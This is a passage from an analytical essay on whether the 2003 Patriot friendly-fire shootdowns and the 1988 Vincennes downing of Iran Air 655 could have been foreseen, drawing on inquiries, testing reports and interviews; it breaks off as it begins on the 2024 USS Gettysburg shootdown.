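*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds detail from unnamed Army sources. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with Echo Battery, the unit that fired, but had left before that night. His sources told him that the track showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. The operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone pressed it. About 100 miles further south, Alpha Battery's screens then showed White's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile too. Alpha's officers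 had more time, and despite an order to launch, they examined the flight data and held their fire.

None of the battalion's data recorders worked that night, so nobody can check this account against a recording. But the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) supports its central point, reporting the military investigation's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile.

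Writers disagree about how many engagements Patriot had in the war, mostly because they count different things. Hawley counts 11 by American units, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18% were friendly fire. CBS News and *Machine Failing* count 12, three of them (25%) involving friendly aircraft. The extra one is the F-16, which a battery targeted but never fired at. Two in 11 is the better figure for how often Patriot launched at the wrong target.

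### The anti-radiation missile criteria

The British inquiry called the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles "very broad" because they had to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as soon as it began an ordinary descent towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Making them so broad was a requirements error, like the flaw in the invented rule.

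Somebody could have found this beforehand by comparing the published flight procedures with the Patriot software's criteria. The procedures set the speeds and heights at which aircraft returned to Ali Al Salem, and the software set the speeds, heights and angles at which it classified an object as an anti-radiation missile. But different organisations held the two sets of numbers. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while the land headquarters in Kuwait commanded the Patriot batteries. The inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if whoever wrote the procedures had considered where the batteries were. The software's criteria were readable, but a reader would also have needed the flight procedures to notice the problem.

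It is harder to establish whether anyone foresaw the fault. *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre's claim in *Army of None* that operational tests had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training. The earliest public source for this appears to be Hawley's 2007 report. His team had spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, some of them classified, and interviewing people at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He wrote that a series of operational tests had shown that the automated engagement logic was prone to misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and information about it had not been included in training, tactics or procedures.

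Hawley's statement is less specific than Scharre's. It concerns track misclassification in general and gives no test dates or error rates. Close to that statement, he lists anti-radiation missiles among the threats that users wrongly believed the system would never confuse with aircraft. The Army's testers appear to have found the general weakness. They may also have found this particular form of it, but the public evidence for that is second-hand.

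According to Hawley, people in the programme knew about the classification problem and assumed that operators would compensate for it. No one tested whether they could. The crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Their training taught them to recognise generic threats and included little about false alarms.

Patriot had also made simulated attacks on friendly aircraft in several exercises. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that soldiers using Patriot in tests with real aircraft would have shot some of them down if their missiles had been live. In one exercise, the simulated missiles would have destroyed all four F-16s in a formation. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports the military's confirmation that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000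 evaluation and had made more simulated attacks on friendly forces in April 2002, eleven months before the invasion. These results gave commanders good reason to expect friendly fire. But a crew in Kuwait could not tell from them which aircraft to worry about, because the public accounts do not specify how many of the mistakes came from classification and how many from IFF or poor coordination.

The criteria were therefore a foreseeable source of error. Testers had foreseen at least the general problem, but nobody acted on it in time.

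### The IFF failures

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, in the war was "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The Board treated Patriot's software and operating philosophy as a separate shortfall, and it did not say that anyone had expected the classification errors.

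The earlier evidence on IFF is strong. UPI, citing a master's thesis by retired Marine officer Jeffrey Chlebowski, describes a 1988 exercise called Green Flag in which Patriot batteries "fired" on 50% of the friendly fighters that strayed into missile zones while IFF and radio were jammed. The rate fell to 6% when IFF was working again. In August 1993, another test put aircraft and air defence missiles in the same airspace, and the National Research Council later called the level of simulated friendly fire unacceptably high.

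An Army lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained after the invasion, reported that too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in the same region. One cause was that ground stations overloaded the aircraft's transponders with queries.

The Tornado's loss shows how several ordinary lapses can cause IFF to fail. Ground crew tested the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. There is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission, and the British inquiry thought a power failure the most likely cause. Some such failures triggered no cockpit warning, and the aircrew could not follow the procedures for flying with a broken transponder without knowing that theirs had failed. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which might have offered a second chance to identify the aircraft, but the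 battery had not loaded the codes, possibly because of its poor link to headquarters.

The classification rule made an IFF failure more dangerous because it treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. The inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. In effect, the software relied on a signal that the Army's exercises had shown to be unreliable.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its transponder and found no negligence. But Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and an air defence system has to cope when they do.

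At least one group had looked for a change of procedure that could protect friendly aircraft when IFF failed. It presented its simulations in a paper, which UPI also describes, at a 1995 modelling workshop. Friendly aircraft within Patriot's range strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. In the simulations, waiting 60 seconds before firing reduced the likelihood of friendly fire by 86% and let no additional hostile aircraft through.

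That remedy would have been hard to apply to the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile flying at 650 metres a second, like the one in the invented example, covers 39 kilometres in a minute. A crew who believed the symbol on their screen could not safely wait a minute. The delay was a safeguard for targets that the software had correctly classified as aircraft.

More people had foreseen the IFF fault than either of the other two, and they had foreseen it earlier. The Defense Science Board wrote that it remained "puzzled" about why the problem had never had enough support to be fixed properly.

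### The false missile tracks

Hawley attributes the track that led to White's death to electromagnetic interference between radars. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) gives a more detailed explanation from Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of Patriot. He suggested that batteries close together picked up signals from each other's radars, and that the software then produced false targets and linked some of them to real aircraft nearby.

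A simplified calculation shows how a stray pulse from another battery could look like a missile. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that takes that long to return comes from an object 150 kilometres away. If the radar treats another battery's pulse as its own echo, it reports an object where there is none. If the stray pulse arrives ten millionths of a second earlier on the next measurement, one second later, the imaginary object seems to have moved 1.5 kilometres closer, which is about the speed of a short-range ballistic missile. Real radars have ways of rejecting stray signals, and Postol, working from public information, could not show exactly how they had failed.

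The Army could have found the problem before the war by running many Patriot radars close together. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to use so many batteries so near one another. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries.

Crews noticed the false tracks weeks before the invasion. Riggs arrived in Kuwait in February 2003 and saw nonexistent missiles appear on the screens of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which included Echo Battery. Soldiers told him they had never seen anything like it before Kuwait. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers then told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18, the same type of aircraft the battalion would destroy in April.

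The battalion reported the problem. Riggs watched an officer write daily reports that he said were going to higher command, and was present when the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so he could not use them to train crews. The rules that let the battalion fire without higher approval did not change. The military's ground rules forbade reporters to mention the problem at the time.

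A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. Pike found an internal Army briefing that the Army had posted online by mistake. According to the briefing, nobody had passed the battery's experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have reduced the problem. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told Riggs that nobody had warned the Navy or Air Force that friendly jets might appear on Patriot screens as missiles.

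Riggs's account of these weeks is stronger evidence than his account of the night of 2 April, because he was present for the events he describes. It also agrees with the Army briefing, and together they show that people had foreseen this fault in some detail. They knew the symptom, where it was occurring and which aircraft type had nearly fallen victim to it. They did not know the cause, so they could not reliably tell a false track from a real one.

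A better warning might not have prevented the shootdown on 2 April. Riggs's sources said the track looked unlike the false ones the crews had learned to doubt, because several batteries appeared to be following it at once. Operators naturally treat that as confirmation. But if the batteries' radars were interfering with one another, several could go wrong for the same reason, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence of a real track than it seemed.

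Experience did eventually change behaviour. According to Riggs's sources, on the day after White's death, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the battalion's command post. The crew had authority to fire but did nothing because they no longer trusted the system.

### Hawley's warning and the automatic mode

John Hawley warned about the broader problem in 1992, while working on automation in command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss. He concluded from research on people and automated systems, and from his own experience with Patriot, that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using the automatic mode. He argued this with the people who developed the system and its training but failed to persuade them, and he set out his case in a paper called *The Human Side of Automation*.

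Hawley writes that the designers included the automatic mode partly because it was available from Safeguard, the nuclear missile defence system that also supplied Patriot's engagement algorithms, and partly because they thought it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Letting a computer run the battle was reasonable for Safeguard, because in a nuclear war the country would accept a high risk of error. But Patriot has to work in conventional wars, among airliners and friendly fighters.

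The Army at first took account of this difference. Studies that Hawley worked on from the late 1970s suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot, it instructed units not to use that mode. Crews switched to automatic during the Scud attacks of 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle every step.

Hawley thinks nobody listened in 1992 mainly because Patriot appeared to have succeeded in 1991. Crews using automatic mode during the 1991 war had reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdown had followed. Patriot had also operated under its most restrictive firing rule, "weapons hold", which allowed launches only in self-defence or on a specific order. The Army concluded that the automation was trustworthy, then reduced its crews' experience and training.

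Hawley's own profession shares some of the blame. For the 2007 report he reviewed two decades of assessments by MANPRINT, the Army programme meant to ensure that soldiers can operate its equipment. Many of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in test results, but the assessors did not raise concerns. The usual response was to call a problem a training issue that could be fixed later, and mostly nobody fixed it. The Army's procedures encouraged this. A programme manager had to produce a plan for correcting an equipment fault, but the evaluators believed they had no power to demand one from the commands responsible for training.

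After the war, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is impressive, but Hawley himself is the source for the quote. Outsiders cannot easily compare the paper's original wording with events, because the 1992 text was unpublished and the Army Research Laboratory issued its version in 2005, after the shootdowns.

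By Hawley's description, the paper applied general findings about automation to air defence. It predicted that crews would trust an automatic system too much and be unable to step in when it went wrong. Nothing suggests that it mentioned anti-radiation criteria or interference between radars. Hawley thinks specialists like him can predict the kinds of error very well, but their timing and number very badly.

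Even so, commanders could have acted on such a warning without knowing any detail of the code, by keeping the batteries out of automatic mode except during a heavy missile attack. The standby order after the Tornado's loss was an attempt at something similar, but it left automatic mode on, and the tactical director either did not know that or forgot it.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. That is roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each of these missiles, which the Board rounded to 4,000 to one. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

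At that ratio, a very small error rate produces a large share of wrong targets. Suppose the software recognises all nine real missiles but also occasionally classifies a friendly flight as a missile.

| Friendly flights classified as missiles | Expected number in 41,000 flights | Share of all "missiles" that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
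| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row matches the two shootdowns. Patriot avoided a fatal mistake on 99.995% of flights, but two of its 11 launches were wrong. The Board made the same point by counting possible encounters between fire units and friendly aircraft. There were about 60 fire units, each with its own radar, so the count ran into the millions. If all 60 had seen every flight, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and one fatal error per million would have been enough to produce two or three shootdowns.

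No realistic test programme could have shown in advance that the rate was low enough. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test records, demonstrating fewer than one error in 20,500 flights takes about 61,500 error-free flights, more than the coalition flew in the whole war. But the Army already had evidence of a problem from exercises in which Patriot kept attacking friendly aircraft. If only one flight in a thousand had strayed into a missile zone, the 6% rate from 1988 would have implied two or three shootdowns in 41,000 flights. The match with the actual shootdowns is partly luck, since the Tornado was following its procedures and the batteries had newer software by 2003. Still, a staff officer could have used the old results to forecast roughly the right number.

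Coyle asked after the war why Patriot was shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had taken off. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but a ban on firing at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the crews saw missile symbols on their screens. It would have been more useful to ask how likely each kind of missile was. Anti-radiation missiles are usually fired from aircraft, so with the Iraqi air force on the ground, an anti-radiation missile symbol was much more likely to be a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

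The ratio also explains why the automatic mode could look sensible to the people who chose it. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas, the same error rate would have made friendly aircraft about two in every 900 targets, and delays by cautious operators might have led to more deaths than the software's mistakes. An engineer who had read all of Patriot's code could not have learned from it whether the missile attacks would be that heavy.

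## Could the Aegis track confusion of 1988 have been foreseen?

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The Vincennes carried Aegis, and its radar data were accurate throughout, unlike in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, when the software falsely reported missiles. Several of the crew still believed that the aircraft was diving towards them when it was climbing. One explanation is that Aegis had moved the airliner to a new track number, as its rules required, and that the old number was then assigned to another aircraft.

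### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the room from which the crew ran the weapons. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft.

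Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Analysts at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory read the Aegis tapes of radar data and key presses at most consoles. They found that the airliner had climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and transmitted only the ordinary IFF code the airport had given it.

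A crew member labeled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy" by hand, following a standing instruction for aircraft coming out of Iran. The written identification rules played no part in the mistake. The doctrine in force that day would label an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the Airbus never exceeded about 385 knots. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

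The more specific label "F-14" came from a quirk of the IFF equipment. The identification operator's unit received replies from one chosen area, which did not follow a moving track unless he moved it. He selected the airliner just after take-off, when the area lay over the airfield, and left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds. The unit picked up a code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. Fogarty's team thought the signal had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions.

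The error was foreseeable to anyone who knew that the listening area stayed where the operator had put it. The inquiry recommended making the area follow the selected track, but it cited no earlier warning about the problem.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Captain Rogers's large screens showed each track's position, course and speed, but its current altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. According to Crowe, Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45. A petty officer who coordinated the air tracks then reported that the aircraft was descending, three other crew members supported him, and Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Crowe called the descent report by far the most puzzling mistake of the day, and Fogarty's team could not reconcile it with the tapes.

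### How number 4474 came to mean another aircraft

Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, offered an explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). She compared the published data with her own interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an account that cleared his crew. Her conclusion is a reconstruction, not an official finding, although several of its steps also appear in Fogarty's timeline.

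Navy ships share their tracks over a radio data link so that every ship sees the same picture. Each ship has its own block of track numbers so that two ships don't give the same number to different aircraft. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had 3400 to 3576.

Both ships detected the airliner within about a minute of each other. The Vincennes numbered it 4474. The Sides reported it as 4130, dropped off the link briefly, and then reported it again as 4131. Neither 4130 nor 4131 belonged to the Sides's block, so the ship broke the link's rules twice. Aegis correctly identified the incoming track and its own as the same aircraft and adopted 4131 as the common number. It released 4474 without alerting the operators.

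Meanwhile the destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, had given the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft. The British destroyer HMS Manchester then joined the Vincennes's link and brought the Spruance's track with it.

| Local time | Event | Aircraft numbered 4474 | Aircraft numbered 4131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Vincennes detects the airliner | Airliner | None |
| 10:18 | Sides reports it as 4131, and Aegis merges the two tracks | None | Airliner |
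| 10:21 | Manchester joins the link and reports a friendly jet | Navy jet | Airliner |
| 10:22 | An operator on the Vincennes looks up 4474 for five seconds | Navy jet | Airliner |
| 40 seconds later | 4474 disappears from the system | None | Airliner |

Rogers told Dotterway that he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. By his account, an operator typed in the four digits instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. Aegis returned the data for the Navy jet, and the operator announced that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Rogers said the jet was descending as it checked in with a radar aircraft. According to some later accounts, it was landing on a carrier.

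Aegis never lost track of the airliner. Dotterway notes that the software also gave each track an internal number, which stayed the same from first detection until the missiles hit. Operators could not see that number and knew the aircraft only by its public number, which could change.

### How well the reconstruction fits the record

Dotterway's best evidence is the speed. One crew member remembered the aircraft flying at about 445 knots and another at 450. The airliner was flying at about 380, while the tapes show the Navy jet at 448 during the five-second look-up. Two people are unlikely to have invented almost exactly the speed of an aircraft they had no reason to know about.

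Her statistics are weaker. She plotted the altitudes that the crew remembered, then removed those that roughly matched the airliner's real climb and a few that fitted neither pattern. The remaining points, from eight crew members, showed a strong downward trend over time, with a correlation of −0.84, or −0.90 when she added the look-up of 4474. But removing most of the evidence for a climb was bound to make the remaining points look more like a descent. One of the eight had no altitude readout at his console and was reporting what he had heard. The eight did not include the petty officer who made the final descent calls.

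The timing is also a problem. If the look-up happened between 10:22 and 10:23, number 4474 had disappeared from the system by about 10:23:40, but Crowe dates the change from correct to incorrect altitudes to just after 10:23:45. Confusion over the number could explain why some crew members remembered hearing of a descent earlier, at 20 to 25 miles, but it is a poorer explanation for the calls in the last 20 seconds. The petty officer also told the inquiry that he had noticed the number change to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

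Fogarty's team suggested a simpler cause for the late calls, that somebody mistook range for altitude. The petty officer may have called out only the range, which others heard as altitude, or he may have read the wrong figure from his display. The two numbers were easy to confuse at that moment because the airliner was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away and at 12,950 feet when it was 10 miles away. A listener who took "twelve" and then "ten" for thousands of feet would have thought the airliner was descending.

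A detail in the endorsement by General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, supports this. Crist wrote that the petty officer had described the aircraft as descending at 1,000 feet per mile. If a person reads miles as thousands of feet, an approaching aircraft will appear to descend at that rate, whatever it is doing. However, the mix-up does not explain the remembered speeds.

Both mistakes may have happened. The look-up of 4474 could have first suggested a fast, descending aircraft at 10:22, and a misread range could have seemed to confirm it a minute later. Nobody can check this, because the ship did not record the internal voice circuits and the tapes did not capture key presses at the captain's position.

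Not all later writers have kept this uncertainty. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), writing as head of the Navy's history office, presents the track-number confusion as fact and says that the report of a descent was true "but for the wrong aircraft". He lists only Fogarty's report and a history of American conflict with Iran as sources, so he adds no new evidence from the ship. Nancy Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, was more careful, concluding in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992) that perhaps nobody would ever know whether stress or the track numbers better explained the discrepancy. She also reported Rogers's claim that Fogarty's team had been briefed on the number change, although the final report did not present it as an explanation.

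### Human error under stress

Before the inquiry's report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that overwrought sailors had misread good data. The published report largely agreed. Fogarty's medical advisers proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit what they see to that expectation. Crist pointed out that the petty officer's own readout must have shown the altitude rising. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him.

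Rogers rejected this explanation, quoting the Navy medical team's report, which called it "highly implausible" for five or more people to share the same misperception while watching their own displays. That objection is strong only if the five reached their conclusions separately. They were listening to the same crowded voice circuits, and Crowe doubted that they had judged independently. One wrong call, whatever its cause, could have persuaded the others.

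The Sides offers a rough comparison with the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the same aircraft climbing and judged it to be no threat. Some of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. The Sides had less advanced equipment, but its crew were not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading straight for them. This suggests the situation aboard the Vincennes mattered a great deal. Carlson did not pass on his assessment, and Cox says Carlson assumed the cruiser had better information.

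Stress is a good explanation for why nobody checked the altitude, but not for why a check was so easy to omit or get wrong. The tapes contain an example unrelated to track numbers. The officer controlling the anti-air weapons kept pressing "engage" without first choosing a weapon, and Aegis kept returning the message "select weapon". Another operator pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar more than 20 times while waiting for him to finish. The software responded consistently. The weapons officer, who had learned the position through on-the-job training, did not select the missile until three seconds after the captain had turned the firing key.

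In October 1988, five psychologists testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association. They blamed "predictable failings in human judgement" under intense stress, made worse by complex technology. If such failings are predictable, designers can plan for them. But the psychologists testified three months after the event, and none had visited the ship. Their evidence supports the view that a mistake of this general kind was foreseeable, but it doesn't show that anyone had foreseen it.

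How much the altitude mattered is also uncertain. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was closing on the ship, had ignored repeated radio warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, a perfect numbering system would probably not have saved the airliner.

### Could a reader have found the hazard in the rules?

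In simplified form, the behaviour that Dotterway describes comes down to four rules:

1. If another ship's track matches one of the ship's own, treat both as one aircraft.
2. Keep one number for that aircraft and release the other.
3. Accept tracks from other ships under the numbers they send.
4. When an operator types a number, show the track that has it now.

Each rule has a good purpose. The first two prevent one aircraft from appearing as two and let a ship follow more aircraft than it has track numbers. Aegis followed all four rules correctly in 1988, so a tester who compared its output with the rules would have passed every step.

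The rules mislead people because they don't account for what operators remember. A person who learned the number 4474 at 10:17 will keep using it until somebody mentions the change. As with many of the spacecraft faults that Robyn Lutz studied, no existing line of code was wrong, but a requirement was missing. The system needed to tell anyone who requested a reassigned number that it had been reassigned. Aegis could have answered a request for 4474 with, for example, "formerly the track now numbered 4131".

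A careful reader could still have foreseen the danger from the rules alone, without a rehearsal at sea. The second and fourth rules are enough to show that an old track number might later bring up no aircraft or the wrong one. The reader would only have had to ask who might still be using the number.

It would have been much harder to judge from the rules how often this would happen. Each block held fewer than 200 numbers. If ten tracks arrive from another group of ships using the same range, and their numbers are effectively random, the chance that one matches a particular released number is at least 5%. For harm to follow, somebody must also ask for the old number at the wrong moment and miss the other figures on the readout. In the recorded look-up, those figures showed the aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, when the airliner was about 20 miles to the north.

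A rehearsal with several ships could have shown how people behave when track numbers change, but only if its planners had arranged for one ship to use numbers outside its block, another to arrive from a different group, and the crew to be too busy to notice. The Vincennes had spent 30 May, five weeks before the shootdown, on an exercise in sharing data with radar aircraft. An exercise in which everybody follows the numbering rules would probably not have revealed the problem.

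*Machine Failing* disputes an account that calls the 1988 coincidence a "freak occurrence", and reports that Roberts described the risks of changing track numbers as well established in a 2023 interview. His recollection is plausible, because the Navy would not have given each ship its own block of track numbers unless it knew that duplicates were dangerous. But neither the article nor the inquiry cites a document from before July 1988 that describes a crew looking up an old number and getting the wrong aircraft.

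The Navy had therefore foreseen the general danger of duplicate track numbers and written a procedure to address it. Aegis did not enforce that procedure, since it accepted a number from outside the Sides's block. The specific problem that Dotterway describes was foreseeable, but there is little evidence that anyone foresaw it. Roberts thought that a track coordinator would normally have spotted the conflict and corrected it, but on 3 July there were only about three minutes to do so.

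### Jaffe's altitude indicator

Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer, gave an earlier and more specific warning about the display. He worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, the main contractor, and wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and few others on the software project had used such equipment in combat.

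Without this, an operator had to remember one altitude, wait, read another and compare them. The airliner was at about 9,200 feet at 10:22 and about 11,200 feet a minute later. The crew had to do this simple subtraction while following other aircraft, listening to several voices and fighting speedboats.

Jaffe recalled in *Machine Failing* that he ended up screaming at his boss about adding an indicator for the rate of change in altitude, but he conceded that RCA's managers had some good arguments. The screen had little space, and more figures might overload the operators. The radar beam was also tall enough to make altitude readings imprecise, which would have made the rate of change even less reliable. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator. Jaffe thought this was the real problem, because the Navy's comments came from senior officers who had not operated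 these systems. RCA sent the Navy a written specification, and the two sides discussed it at a single meeting of a few hours.

After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy examine a way of showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Jaffe remembers requesting something close to this more than ten years earlier.

Whether an indicator showing ascent or descent would have helped depends on which mistake the crew made. If someone mistook range for altitude, a clear "ascending" beside the airliner's symbol could have exposed the error at once. If an operator looked up the Navy jet by mistake, the indicator would have correctly shown that jet as "descending" and made the false report more convincing. The indicator would have been safer on the large screens, where it would have stayed attached to the airliner's symbol whatever track number people used.

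Jaffe says he foresaw that crews would struggle to tell a climb from a descent on the display, and that RCA considered his proposal but did not act on it. He is not reported to have warned about track numbers. His account is credible and detailed, but he gave it in 2023, nearly half a century after the argument, and the article cites no memo from the time.

### The 1988 report on Aegis tests

The best-documented warning concerns how Aegis was tested. GAO, the congressional auditors who later investigated Dhahran, reviewed the Pentagon's testing of six weapon systems, including Aegis. They held their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so the shootdown did not influence what they learned about Aegis. Their report, *Weapons Testing*, appeared on 26 July 1988, about three weeks after the shootdown.

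According to *Machine Failing*'s summary of the report, GAO found a long list of limitations at RCA's test site in Moorestown, New Jersey. The site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version of Aegis tested there differed from the one on ships. At the test ranges, threats could come only from a predictable area, and crews could see other aircraft leave just before an attack began. The crews could therefore work out roughly when the attack would come, from where and what kind it would be.

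A crew in such a test knows that the next fast object is a target. The test shows whether the radar can follow it and the missile can hit it, but shows little about whether the crew can recognise an airliner in the middle of a gun battle. The radar and missiles worked over the Strait of Hormuz, where Aegis tracked the Airbus accurately and both missiles hit.

GAO had thus foreseen that the test results might reveal too little about combat, but its findings were still unpublished on 3 July and nobody had acted on them. The warning was also too general to help the crew because, as described, it covered neither changing track numbers nor misread altitudes. A captain who had read it would have had reason to distrust the test record, but would not have known which of his crew's reports to doubt. Its practical use would have been to make the Navy stage harder trials. Fogarty's recommendations after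 the shootdown included exercises to test how well ships could sort out crowded air traffic.

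## Did decades of use and correction make Patriot and Aegis predictable?

By 2024, the American armed forces had operated Patriot and Aegis for about forty years. Failures become rarer when a team fixes each fault as it appears and otherwise leaves the program unchanged, as in the bug-removal experiment that Butler and Finelli used. One might therefore expect few surprises from weapons this old.

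Engineers removed many faults, but the Army and Navy kept adding functions, data links and new kinds of target. Testers kept finding errors in how the systems identified aircraft. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a recently modernised Aegis cruiser, shot down an American jet and narrowly missed another.

### Patriot after 2003

The quickest change after the two Patriot shootdowns was to the rules for firing. According to Hawley, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Batteries then needed specific permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives before they can get it. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and he wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. A clean record under such rules is weak evidence about the software, because the batteries rarely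 have the chance to fire at the wrong target.

The Army also added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach operators how to question a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts that the system is sometimes wrong. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and the operators faced something they had never seen.

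Hawley gives no dates or numbers for these incidents, but test reports from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office Philip Coyle once headed, support him. In late 2008 the Army ran ground tests of a new version of the Patriot software. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, DOT&E's 2009 summary, reports that Patriot met most of its objectives but misclassified some targets, engaged some that it should have left alone and failed to engage others.

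DOT&E reported in 2016 that one later version performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. Engineers designed the next version, PDB-8, partly to improve identification and reduce false tracks, two of the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. In its first tests, PDB-8 sent too many IFF queries, and its IFF seemed to work less well than the old version's. The excess queries were a serious defect because such overloads were one reason friendly aircraft had gone unidentified in exercises before 2003. The Army changed the software again and scheduled another test.

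By 2018 DOT&E judged PDB-8 to be as good as the previous version or better, but it also listed long-standing shortfalls in training and reliability, and new problems with how well the equipment suited its operators. The upgrade was an improvement overall, but it had temporarily worsened one of the functions it was meant to repair.

Flight tests could not show how often Patriot would attack friendly aircraft. In fiscal year 2016 its interceptors destroyed all nine of their targets (five ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and an aircraft), but the crew was supposed to shoot down every one. DOT&E wanted the Army to test Patriot in large exercises with many types of aircraft, and to launch targets without announcing the time. In 1988, GAO had criticised the Aegis tests for being similarly predictable.

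The Army had also put off a flight test against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target. Thirteen years after Patriot mistook a Tornado for such a missile, DOT&E was still asking for a flight test to check the Army's models of that threat.

### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships and aircraft around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The force was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. The U.S. Navy had upgraded the cruiser's combat system during a modernisation completed in fiscal 2023. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio reporting project, the ship carried the latest version of Aegis.

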